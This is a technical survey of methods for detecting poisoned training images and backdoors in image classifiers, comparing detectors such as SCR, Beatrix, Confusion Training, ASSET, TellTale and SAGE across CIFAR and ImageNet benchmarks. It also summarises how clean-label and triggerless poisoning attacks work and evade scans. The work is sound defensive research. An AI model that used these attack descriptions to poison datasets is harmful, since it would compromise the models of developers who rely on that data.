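Some backdoors work only on images from one original class. The white square might make the model label trucks as airplanes but have no effect on frogs. The model must learn to combine the trigger with the features of a truck, so the trigger no longer dominates the feature vector, and the poisoned images' vectors overlap with those of real airplanes. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested activation clustering against this kind of backdoor on a traffic-sign dataset. At a threshold that caught 95% of attacked classes, it also flagged 77.5% of clean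 ones, whereas it had flagged none when the backdoor worked on every class.

The SCAn method uses information from the other classes. It treats each feature vector as the sum of two parts, r = μ + e, where μ is the same for every image in a class and e is variation such as lighting or angle. SCAn assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class and estimates it from a reference set.

For each class, SCAn then compares a description of the data that has a single centre μ with one that has two centres, for clean and poisoned images. Both use the same variation e. The test statistic is J = 2 log(P₂/P₁), where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the observed features under one and two centres. A second centre nearly always improves the fit a little, so SCAn flags a class only if its J is far above that of the others. It measures how far J is from the median in units of the median absolute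 deviation (the typical distance of a class's J from the median), which a few extreme classes hardly affect. The cut-off is exp(2), or about 7.4 of these units after a standard rescaling.

On the traffic signs, SCAn flagged 95% of attacked classes and 0.15% of clean ones. Against a single backdoor, a clean reference set 1% the size of the training set was enough, and even 0.3% worked. With the 1% set, SCAn began to miss attacked classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class. Its assumption of shared variation suits faces and traffic signs better than a mixture of animals and vehicles, though it also did well on CIFAR-10, which is such a mixture.

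### Beatrix, AGPD and FLARE: using other traces

SCAn looks for a difference between two averages and models the variation around them as a bell curve. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that both choices fail when each poisoned image has its own trigger, because the difference between the averages shrinks. They also found that about 60% of the features they tested did not follow a bell curve.

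Beatrix examines how features occur together. An inner layer of an image model has many channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. Beatrix multiplies the responses of two channels position by position, adds up the products, and repeats this for every pair of channels. The sums form a table called a Gram matrix. Suppose two channels each respond with 1 at one position and 0 everywhere else. Their entry is 1 if those positions match and 0 if they don't, even though each channel's average is the same in both cases. Beatrix also computes Gram matrices from higher powers of the responses, up to the fourth in most of the experiments. Higher powers give more weight to strong responses.

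For every entry, Beatrix takes the median over clean images of the class and allows ten median absolute deviations on either side. An image's score is the average amount by which its entries fall outside these limits. The defender also uses clean images to set the threshold. Setting it at the score that 95% of them stay below, for example, gives a false positive rate of about 5%. A further statistical test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, identifies the attacked class. Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix for images arriving at a deployed model, but it can also scan a training set. They used 30 clean images per class, though eight were enough to find the attacked class.

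*Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei et al., 2023) introduces AGPD, a method for detecting poisoned images whose features are close to those of clean images. AGPD uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the features, which shows how the score would change if each feature changed slightly. A clean image of an airplane and a poisoned image of a frog with a white square can have similar features but gradients that point in different directions.

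AGPD measures the angle between each image's gradient and the gradient of one clean reference image. These angles spread much more widely in an attacked class than in a clean one, so AGPD flags classes whose spread is far above the median, using the same cut-off as SCAn, e². Within a flagged class, it finds the gradient furthest from the reference and removes images whose gradients are much closer to that one than to the reference. It repeats this step on the remaining images and decides where to stop based on when their distribution settles. AGPD needs at least one clean image per class, and the tests used ten.

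In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) question which layer scans should use. They studied attacks with many target classes, such as those that assign every triggered image to the next class in the list. When such an attack used a patch trigger, poisoned images were distinct from clean ones in the shallow and middle layers of a CIFAR-10 model, but less so in the deeper layers that most scans use.

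FLARE collects evidence from all hidden layers. It puts the channels on a common scale and records the most unusual response in each. It then compresses these values and clusters the whole dataset without dividing it by label. Deep layers tend to separate classes, such as frogs and trucks, which would split the clean images into many clusters, so FLARE drops layers from the end until the clean images cluster together. Finally, it splits the data in two and labels the more tightly packed group as poisoned, since poisoned images share trigger features. FLARE doesn't need known clean images or an estimate of the number of poisoned ones. But it always labels one of the two groups as poisoned, so it assumes that the dataset contains poison.

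### SCR: a separate baseline for every image

Clean images of the same class can differ greatly. A photo of an airliner on a runway may lie far from the class average just because most of the other photos show planes in the sky. SCR, the method of Yang and colleagues, handles this by building a separate baseline for each image from clean reference images with the same label.

**Reconstruction.** Let h be the feature vector of the image under inspection and h₁, h₂, … those of the references. SCR finds the non-negative weights α₁, α₂, …, summing to 1, that minimise ‖h − Σ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖². Σ αⱼhⱼ is a convex combination, or weighted average, of the references' feature vectors. The λ term penalises putting all the weight on a few references.

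**Residual.** SCR subtracts the reconstruction from h. The residual r is the part of the image's features that the references can't account for.

Suppose the references are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and ignore λ. Weighted averages of these three points fill the triangle between them. A clean image at (1, 2) lies inside the triangle, so its residual is (0, 0). A clean but unusual image at (−1, 1) lies just outside, and its residual is (−1, 0). Two poisons at (5, 5) and (4, 6) have their best reconstructions at (2, 2) and (1, 3). Although their original features differ, both have the residual (3, 3), which is the shift they share.

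For each class, SCR fits the residuals with a mixture of two bell curves of equal width, (1 − π)N(0, I) + πN(u, I). The first is centred on zero, where the residuals of clean images should lie. The second is centred on an unknown shift u and contains an unknown share π of the images. SCR estimates u and π with expectation-maximisation, an iterative algorithm.

**Class screening.** SCR computes the strength of each class's shift, ‖u‖/√d, where d is the number of features. It examines a class further only if this strength exceeds the median across classes by more than ten median absolute deviations. It keeps all images in the other classes.

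In a class that exceeds the limit, SCR scores each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u. In the example, that direction is (1, 1)/√2, so the poisons score 4.2, the ordinary clean image scores 0 and the unusual clean image scores −0.7.

**Threshold.** SCR reconstructs each reference from the other references of its class and scores the residual in the same direction. The threshold is s̄ + tσ̂√(1 + 1/m), where s̄ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the m reference scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of small samples. The default setting is meant to flag 1% of clean images. With 30 references, it puts the threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If there were only three references, the threshold would be 8 standard deviations above the mean, and many poisoned images could score below it.

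### Which parts of SCR matter

Yang and colleagues replaced the components one at a time. They averaged the results over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Each cell gives the true positive rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71 / 1.96 | 99.87 / 0.43 | 99.81 / 0.23 |
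| Baseline is the average of all references | 90.51 / 0.58 | 77.48 / 0.01 | 44.44 / 0.04 |
| Baseline is the nearest reference | 18.13 / 0.16 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Baseline is the average of the five nearest | 80.08 / 0.37 | 88.36 / 0.01 | 65.56 / 0.04 |
| No class screening | 99.81 / 47.07 | 99.87 / 56.22 | 99.81 / 63.03 |
| Score is the size of the residual | 70.23 / 0.72 | 15.97 / 0.02 | 25.48 / 0.03 |

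Without class screening, SCR would delete about half or more of the clean images. The mixture always fits some shift, even in a clean class, where the shift reflects a chance pattern in the inspected images. The inspected images then score high in that direction, but the references don't, because they weren't used to choose it. With screening, SCR flagged no class in any of the three unpoisoned datasets.

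Scoring images by the size of their residuals also fails, because a clean image has a large residual when the references don't cover its kind of scene. Size alone doesn't distinguish that residual from a shift that hundreds of images share.

Inside an attacked class, SCR can still delete many clean images. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean-label poisons made up 500 of the 5,000 images in the target class, and only that class exceeded the screening limit. The average false positive rate for this attack was 2.44%, or about 1,200 of the 49,500 clean images. If all the wrongly deleted images came from the target class, SCR deleted more than a quarter of its 4,500 clean images, far above the nominal 1%. The fitted direction is probably biased toward the inspected images here as well.

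### What SCR needs, and where it stops working

Detection improved as the number of reference images rose from three to about 30 per class, after which the true positive rate levelled off. Thirty per class means 3,000 checked images for CIFAR-100 and 30,000 for ImageNet-1K.

The references also have to be clean, and checking by eye may miss a faint trigger. Beatrix still worked with five of its 30 references per class poisoned, and SCAn with up to 17% poisoned. SCR seems more vulnerable because a poisoned reference brings the trigger's features into its weighted average. SCR could then use that reference to reconstruct other poisoned images, leaving only a small residual.

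Yang and colleagues designed SCR for attacks with a single target class. Its screening compares each class with the median, so if an attacker targets more than half of the classes, the median class is poisoned too and the attacked classes may not stand out. AGPD's screening relies on the same kind of comparison, but FLARE avoids it by clustering all classes together. Attackers can also target the features themselves. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images so close to clean ones in feature space that the spectral signatures defense found none of them in most tests.

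## Scanning by how images behave in training, and how the scanners compare

Feature scans examine a model trained in the ordinary way, and an attacker can choose an attack that keeps the poisoned images from standing out in that model. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out that once the attacker has supplied the data, only the defender decides how to train on it, an advantage defenders rarely use. A model trained only for detection doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it treats poisoned and clean images differently.

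Two methods, Confusion Training and ASSET, change the training to create that difference. A third, TellTale, trains normally but records how each image's loss changes over time.

### Confusion Training: blocking the ordinary task

Confusion Training stops the model from learning ordinary recognition but leaves the backdoor learnable. It works as follows:

1. Train a trial model on the suspect data as usual.
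2. Train it for another 6,000 steps. Each step uses a batch of suspect images with their given labels and a batch of clean reference images with random wrong labels. The loss is (L_suspect + 19 L_reference)/20, so the wrong labels count 19 times as much as the given ones.
3. Flag every suspect image whose label matches the model's answer.

In the running example, a reference photograph of a frog might be labeled "truck" in one step and "cat" in another. These changing labels keep the model from learning what frogs look like, even though clean frogs in the suspect data still have the correct label. But no reference image has a white square, so nothing contradicts the link between the square and "airplane". By the end, the model usually misclassifies a clean frog but still classifies a frog with the square as "airplane", which matches its false label.

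The decision in step 3 needs no numerical threshold. The wrong labels have to keep changing, because the model could memorise fixed ones and then fit the whole suspect set as well. The method also never gives a reference image its true label, which pushes accuracy on clean images below chance and so reduces false positives. If the reference images have no labels, the trial model's predictions are good enough to use instead.

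The full method runs six rounds. Each new round trains on the suspect images with the lowest losses so far, starting with half the dataset and ending with 1%, so poisons make up a growing share of the training images. Finally, the method tests whether two bell curves fit each class's features much better than one does, and keeps only the flags in classes where they do.

With 2,000 reference images, Qi and colleagues found at least 96% of the poisons from each of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 3.5% or less. On ImageNet-1K, they found at least 99.5% for three attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean images. The scan took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 minutes for spectral signatures on the same graphics card. With only 250 reference images, the false positive rate rose as high as 21%. The scan gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often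 failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121.

Confusion Training depends on the model still being able to learn the trigger when it can't learn ordinary recognition. Narcissus, a clean-label attack that works at very low poisoning rates, breaks this assumption because its trigger is closely tied to the target class's normal features. In two later tests with 25 Narcissus images in CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found none of them in one test and three in the other.

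### ASSET: pushing the losses apart

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also uses clean reference images, but without labels. It alternates between adjusting the model to lower a loss on the reference images and adjusting it to raise the loss on the suspect images. The two steps roughly cancel out for clean suspect images, because these resemble the references. Poisoned images are affected mainly by the second step, so they end up with a high loss.

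The loss on the reference images is the variance of the model's raw class scores, (1/k) Σ(fᵢ − f̄)², where k is the number of classes, fᵢ is the score for class i, and f̄ is the average score. With three classes, scores of (2, 2, 2) give a loss of 0 and scores of (4, 1, 1) give a loss of 2. Lowering this loss trains the model to give all classes equal scores on clean images. The same formula works for the suspect images, but if they have labels, ordinary classification loss gives good results sooner.

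This simple version works poorly when poisons are rare, because the second step then acts almost entirely on clean images. It also works poorly on backdoors that take a long time to learn, since the model may memorise every image first. ASSET therefore adds a filter, a small network that learns to tell suspect images from references using the trial model's outputs. The filter can't tell clean suspect images from references, so the images it most confidently labels as suspect are likely to be poisoned, and ASSET raises the loss only on those.

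To set the threshold, ASSET fits a bell curve to the half of the images with the lowest losses. It flags every image whose loss is so high that the curve's density there is below 10⁻⁶. This doesn't require an estimate of the number of poisons, but it assumes that they make up less than half of the dataset.

With 1,000 reference images, ASSET found an average of 95.8% of the poisons from seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.49% of clean images. It found 23 of the 25 Narcissus images. Its lead over other detectors was larger when the developer fine-tuned an existing model instead of training from scratch. Poisoned and clean features overlap more in a fine-tuned model, where ASSET averaged 97.2% and SPECTRE, the next best detector, averaged 70.4%. On images without labels, ASSET averaged 95%, while none of five other detectors exceeded 26%.

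ASSET does much worse on a dataset with no poisons. Gao, Peng and colleagues, in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, ran it on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and it flagged 37% of the images, or about 18,500, so a developer can't use ASSET to find out whether a dataset is poisoned. The filter probably selects the most unusual clean images, and the second step then raises their losses. In the same paper, ASSET found only 73% of the poisons for a backdoor that worked only on images from one original class, and flagged 38% of the clean images.

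### TellTale: the spectrum of an image's loss

Some scans look for images that the model learns unusually early. Gao and colleagues found that this isn't a reliable sign. In their experiments, poisons for a backdoor limited to one original class often had higher losses than clean images, and Narcissus poisons always did. TellTale, their method, ignores the early part of training and examines how the loss fluctuates later:

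1. Train normally and record every image's loss after each pass through the data.
2. Discard the passes before the loss on held-back images levels off. In one run of 120 passes, this left passes 93 to 120.
3. Compress each remaining sequence with an encoder, a small network that reduces noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which splits the result into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength and timing of each.
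5. Group the results with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN and flag the images outside the main group.

Suppose one image's loss goes 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and another's goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3. The averages are the same, but the first varies only in a wave that repeats every two passes, and the second only in waves that take four. (TellTale does this on the compressed sequences, not the raw losses.)

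The threshold is a distance between these spectra. By default, DBSCAN starts or extends a group wherever at least four images lie within a distance of 5. It doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, so it can leave a clean dataset as one group. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with 2-means, which always makes two groups, the scan flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

The paper's summary gives a true positive rate of at least 95.52% and a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. These are the main image tests:

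| Dataset | Attack and poisoning rate | Poisons found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend, 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Warp, 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Per-image pattern, 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Narcissus, 0.05% | 95.52% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | One original class only, 2% | 97.55% | 0.45% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Patch, 1% | 98.42% | 0.07% |
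| Tiny ImageNet | Blend, 1% | 99.75% | 0.12% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | One original class only, 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | 1.24% |

Both summary figures come from the Narcissus test, for which the paper also gives a true positive rate of 96%, or 24 of 25 images. The results are good, but the false positive rates in the last two rows exceed the stated maximum of 0.61%. So does the 1.97% rate in a test with Adap-Blend, an attack designed to hide from feature scans.

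In the Narcissus test, TellTale flagged about 305 clean images and 24 poisons, a precision of about 7%.

In the tests with warped and per-image poisons, about 60% of the poisons that TellTale missed did not produce the attacker's answer in the trained model, so they were probably doing little harm. The model misclassified about 59% of the clean images that TellTale wrongly flagged, so deleting flagged images removes more difficult clean images than easy ones.

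### PSBD and sharpness-aware training

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, and developers normally use it during training to discourage memorisation. PSBD applies it to the finished trial model and measures how far the predictions for each image shift. A small shift is suspicious because a strong trigger should keep the prediction on the attacker's chosen answer, whereas the prediction for an ordinary image depends on many features, some of which dropout can remove. PSBD needs little compute because it only runs the images through an existing model.

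Sharpness-aware training helps other detectors. Ordinary training minimises the loss L(θ) over the weights θ. Sharpness-aware training instead minimises the highest loss L(θ + ε) that any change ε up to a set size can produce, so that the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Each step takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training. According to Yang and colleagues, this training amplifies a model's response to triggers. The defender trains a model this way, then runs an existing scan on it with that scan's own score and threshold. Yang and colleagues tested this with Beatrix, which detects unusual combinations of features, and call the combined method SAM-Beatrix.

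### Nine detectors side by side

Yang and colleagues compared their own method, SCR, with eight other detectors on the same twelve attacks. Three of the attacks, all clean-label, were too weak to use on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Detectors that need clean references received 30 per class. SPECTRE also received the target class and the number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know. Each cell gives the average true positive rate followed by the average false positive rate, in percent.

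| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | 74.07 / 19.94 | 54.76 / 2.46 | 53.02 / 4.08 |
| SCAn | 39.99 / 0.00 | 65.91 / 0.00 | 65.73 / 0.00 |
| Beatrix | 81.17 / 3.88 | 37.40 / 3.73 | 53.73 / 10.55 |
| FLARE | 41.25 / 10.25 | 52.69 / 1.08 | 33.26 / 0.25 |
| AGPD | 71.19 / 4.08 | 43.32 / 0.18 | 63.93 / 15.77 |
| Confusion Training | 80.27 / 2.84 | 61.95 / 1.31 | 87.00 / 1.23 |
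| SPECTRE (with extra information) | 85.95 / 3.09 | 65.58 / 0.59 | 66.13 / 0.29 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.17 / 5.01 | 68.82 / 5.05 | 77.82 / 5.04 |
| SCR | 99.71 / 1.96 | 99.87 / 0.43 | 99.81 / 0.23 |

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images in every test. On every dataset, each of the other eight scanners found less than 80% for at least one attack. The best of these eight was SPECTRE on CIFAR-10, SAM-Beatrix on CIFAR-100 and Confusion Training on Tiny ImageNet.

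Several of these detectors either work well or fail completely, so an average detection rate of 80% doesn't mean that a detector catches about 80% of the poisons in every test. SCAn identified the attacked class in 17 of the 30 tests, and in those it found at least 90% of the poisons with almost no false positives. In the other 13 it found nothing useful. FLARE found at least 88% of the poisons in some tests and at most 7% in the rest. Confusion Training found none in six tests and at least 77% in all the others. It probably failed in those six because its final test picked the wrong classes, which would leave every poison in place.

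Sharpness-aware training raised Beatrix's average on all three datasets, by 31 percentage points on CIFAR-100. But against the blended attack on CIFAR-10, the share of poisoned images Beatrix found fell from 96% to 73%.

The low averages on the two larger datasets partly reflect how Yang and colleagues set up the attacks. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images, 500 in each of 200 classes, so poisoning 1% of it with changed labels puts 1,000 poisons in a class with about 500 clean images. In six of the nine attacks on this dataset, poisons outnumbered the clean images of the target class by about two to one or more, which defeats any method that treats the majority of a class as clean. With the patch trigger, SPECTRE treated the poisons as the normal images. It found 50.8% of the poisons and flagged 0.50% of all clean images, which is about 495, or nearly every clean image in the class.

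Anyone who counted the images per class might catch an attacker who did this to a balanced dataset. SPECTRE did much better with fewer poisons. On CIFAR-100, it found all 50 poisons from an attack that altered a tenth of one class.

### How far to trust the ranking

This comparison, like the tests by Qi, Pan and Gao and their colleagues, comes from a paper that ranks its own detector first. The four papers' results for other people's detectors are more useful, especially where they agree.

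Confusion Training averaged about 99% over eleven CIFAR-10 attacks in its own paper, 84% over seven in the ASSET paper and 80% over twelve in the SCR paper. Without the attacks it missed entirely, the last two averages rise to 97% and 96%. The three papers therefore report similar results for the attacks it detects, and differ mainly in whether they include attacks that defeat it. Yang and colleagues also gave it only 300 reference images on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,000 in its own paper's main tests. This may have contributed to the failures, although in the original paper a small reference set mostly caused extra false positives.

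SPECTRE shows a similar pattern. Its paper tested pixel and wave-shaped triggers, and Yang and colleagues confirm that it works on waves, catching 99.8% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10. But it caught only 54% of the images poisoned by warping, a trigger its paper had not tested, even though it was given the target class.

SCR beats the other eight scanners by a large margin, but these tests don't compare it with ASSET or TellTale, or measure whether it detects Narcissus poisons.

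### Choosing a scan

The choice depends first on whether the developer has clean reference images. If the developer has about 30 labelled images per class, SCR is the best starting point. It has the strongest results, flagged nothing in three unpoisoned datasets and needs only one ordinary trial model. If the developer has a few thousand unlabelled reference images and can accept about twice the computing time, Confusion Training is a reasonable choice. ASSET suits unlabelled training data and fine-tuning, but only when there is other evidence of poisoning.

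Among the scanners that work without references, TellTale has the best reported results, though they come only from its authors. It requires the developer to record every image's loss during training, so it can't work from a finished model alone. FLARE can, but it found less than 80% of the poisons in 17 of the 30 tests above.

A suspected type of attack can change the choice:

- **A backdoor limited to one original class.** Confusion Training and TellTale both found about 97% in the test by Gao and colleagues, with false positive rates of 2.35% and 0.45%. ASSET is a poor choice here.
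- **A backdoor with many target classes.** SCR may not notice it, because it looks for a class that differs from the rest. Confusion Training found 86.6% of the poisons when the trigger moved every class to the next one in the list.
- **A clean-label attack like Narcissus.** ASSET and TellTale found more than 90% of the poisons. Confusion Training is unsuitable.

A developer with no particular suspicion and enough computing time can run two scans that rely on different signs and inspect everything either one flags. On Tiny ImageNet, Confusion Training and SAM-Beatrix together would have found at least 85% of the poisons from every attack, with an average false positive rate of at most 6.3%. But both scans can miss most of the poisons from the same attack. On CIFAR-100, Confusion Training found none of the warped images and SAM-Beatrix found 32%.

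## Finding correctly labelled poisons with a few verified examples

Scans such as SPECTRE and SCR look for the shift that a shared trigger produces in the features of many images. In a triggerless attack, the attacker computes a separate faint change for each photograph, so two poisons from the same attack may have no visible pattern in common. In most tests the attacker can alter each pixel by at most 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. Checking the labels doesn't help either, because the labels are correct, as in clean-label backdoors.

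### How the attacks work

Three triggerless attacks recur in tests of defences. The oldest is feature collision (the altered dogs with the features of a cat), which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. When they retrained only the last layer of an existing network, one poison was enough in all 1,099 trials. This was easier because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image. When they retrained the whole network, its inner layers adapted and moved the poison back among the other images of its class. The attack then took about 50 poisons and worked at most 60% of the time.

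Feature collision tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know which network the developer uses. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) therefore surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space and keeps it near their centre. If the last layer classifies all the surrounding points as "dog", it must also classify every point between them as "dog". Keeping the target central leaves a margin for error when the developer's network computes slightly different features.

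Gradient matching alters correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes a model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on the target image with a false label. It does this by matching the gradients of the loss, which determine how the weights change. An attacker could add the falsely labelled target image itself, but a reviewer might notice it. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) give the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. Reviewers find that every training image is correctly labelled, and the scanner works until that bag arrives. Altering 0.1% of ImageNet was enough to make a newly trained model misclassify a chosen image.

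Narcissus and Wicked Oddities are clean-label backdoors that get the model to learn the trigger in different ways. Narcissus uses a trigger that resembles the target class's own features. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) poisoned 50 images, or 0.05% of Tiny ImageNet, and reached an attack success rate of 85.81%, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks at the same poisoning rate.

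*Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) keeps an ordinary trigger but puts it on unusual images of the target class. The model has difficulty learning these images from their natural features, so it relies more on the trigger. In CIFAR-10 tests, adding a patch to a tenth of the target class's images gave an attack success rate of 45% when those images were chosen at random and 92% when unusual ones were chosen. Both attacks need only images of the target class, so someone who contributes a single class to a dataset could carry them out.

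### What reviewers miss

In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies to measure how well people find poisons. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 100 poisons from a different attack, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators caught about 92% of the poisons when the attack changed only labels, and 89% when it changed both images and labels. But the 15 annotators who checked clean-label backdoors missed over 86% of the poisons, compared with about 90% for someone flagging a tenth of the images at random.

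All five of those clean-label attacks used triggers, though triggerless attacks change images about as faintly. The test images were only 32 pixels wide, so the result may differ for larger photographs.

A missed poison does the most harm if it ends up in the reference set. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in an image and learns from 100 clean references. It caught 99.95% of patch poisons, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 references was poisoned. For a method that removes backdoors from finished models, poisoning eight of its 1,000 references raised the attack success rate from 13% to 82%. Beatrix and SCAn tolerate far more contamination, so the damage depends on how a method uses its references.

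### Deep k-NN: comparing an image's label with its neighbours'

Deep k-NN needs no reference set. For each training image, it finds the k images with the most similar features and flags the image if its label differs from the most common label among them. A poisoned image of a dog, labelled "dog" but with features similar to a cat's, has mostly cat images as neighbours, so Deep k-NN flags it.

If k is too small, the nearest neighbours of a poison may be other poisons with the same label. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) explain that k should be more than twice the number of poisons, so that poisons can't form a majority of the neighbours. Since the defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, the paper recommends a k of one to two times the size of a class. With k = 5,000 on CIFAR-10, the defence found 799 of 800 feature-collision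 poisons and deleted 0.6% of the clean images. It also found all 510 poisons from a forerunner of bullseye polytope, but deleted 4.3% of the clean images.

The vote depends on the training set containing many images of the target's true class. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker may want to target an object that belongs to none of the classes. The poisons then have no large group of differently labelled neighbours to outvote them, so a defender has to raise k and discard more clean images.

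### EPIC: looking for isolated gradients

An attack can fail even if most of its poisons stay in the training set. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that only about 8% of gradient-matching poisons, or 40 of 500, were responsible for the attack's success when a model was trained from scratch. Small pixel changes can bring the gradients of only some photographs close enough to the target's. Each effective poison starts from a different photograph and changes in a different way, so its gradient differs from those of its class and of the other poisons.

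Their defence, EPIC, removes isolated images during training:

1. Train normally for a few passes.
2. In each class, choose the images whose gradients best represent the others. These make up 10% to 30% of the dataset.
3. Assign every image to the representative with the nearest gradient.
4. Delete each representative that has no other image assigned to it. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 every few passes.

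In their tests, EPIC cut the success of gradient matching from 45% to 1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.0% to 90.3%.

### Meta-Sift: selecting a clean subset

Meta-Sift selects images that are almost certainly clean and leaves the rest unsorted. It relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean images will have a high loss on poisoned ones. Ideally, it would choose the subset B that maximises the total loss Σ L(θ_B, z) over all images z outside B, where θ_B are the weights of a model trained on B.

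Trying every subset is impossible, so a small network gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 based on its loss. Training alternates between the classifier and this network during one pass through the data. Meta-Sift does this five times, weights randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each image, and averages the results. It then selects the images with the highest average weights in each class.

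In tests of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including feature collision and Narcissus, the sets of 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected contained no poisons. Its selections are reliable only up to about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model but more than enough for a reference set. Meta-Sift also assumes that poisons make up less than half of each class.

### SAGE: a vote that includes known poisons

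SCR and similar scans use reference sets that contain only clean images, so they have examples only of what normal images look like. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) adds a few confirmed poisons, which indicate where in feature space to look for others.

SAGE computes features with a network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100. During training, the network predicts the class of some images by a vote among other images, where more similar images count more. This teaches it to give similar images similar features. The network then stays fixed, so poisons in the suspect dataset can't influence it. Training happens once and takes about 30 minutes, and scanning 50,000 images takes four minutes.

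To check an image, SAGE runs the same kind of vote on whether it is poisoned:

ĝ = Σ exp(τsⱼ)gⱼ / Σ exp(τsⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the image and reference j, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The mark gⱼ is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much more weight the closest references get. SAGE deletes the image if ĝ is at least 0.5.

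Suppose there are three references and τ is 10:

| Reference | Similarity | Weight, exp(10s) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known poison | 0.8 | 2,981 | 1 |
| Clean image A | 0.7 | 1,097 | 0 |
| Clean image B | 0.5 | 148 | 0 |

The vote is 2,981/(2,981 + 1,097 + 148) = 0.71, so SAGE deletes the image. If its similarity to the known poison were 0.6, that reference's weight would be 403 and the vote would be 0.24, so SAGE would keep the image.

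On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues used 22 references: two clean images from each class and two poisons. Because the clean references outnumber the poisons ten to one, SAGE deletes an image only if it is clearly more similar to the poisons. If the image is equally similar to all the clean references and equally similar to both poisons, its similarity to the poisons must exceed its similarity to the clean references by at least ln(10)/τ. The network learns τ during training, and the paper reports a value of about 13 in one experiment and 3.5 in another with the same main settings. The required difference is 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, so it isn't clear how strict the tested version was.

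The clean references need to cover every class. With randomly drawn references, SAGE wrongly deleted 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 with a balanced set. It also needed about five known poisons instead of two to find a similar number of other poisons.

### How SAGE compares

Han and colleagues tested feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10, each with 500 poisons and three limits on the pixel changes. In each of the nine settings, SAGE found an average of at least 480 poisons and deleted 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. For changes of up to 16 brightness levels, each cell in this table gives the poisons found, the clean images deleted and the remaining attack success rate.

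| Defence | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | – / – / 100% | – / – / 95% |
| SAGE | 496 / 336 / 0% | 480 / 417 / 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 176 / 188 / 0% | 39 / 186 / 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 84 / 916 / 35% | 51 / 949 / 40% |
| EPIC | 481 / 8,756 / 15% | 60 / 20,115 / 5% |

Deep k-NN found far fewer poisons than it did in its own paper, probably because the strict limit on pixel changes left most poisons among images of their own class, where their labels match their neighbours'. The number of bullseye poisons it found rose from 65 to 219 as the limit rose from 8 levels to 22. The comparison is also unfair to Meta-Sift, because the researchers deleted the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, although it is designed to pick out the cleanest ones.

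Against gradient matching, EPIC deleted about 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poisons, fewer than random deletion would have removed. The attack still mostly failed, which fits the finding that only a few poisons matter. The ineffective poisons tend to have similar gradients, and EPIC keeps images whose gradients cluster together, so it would keep many of them. SAGE reduced the attack success rate to the same level while deleting about one-fiftieth as many clean images.

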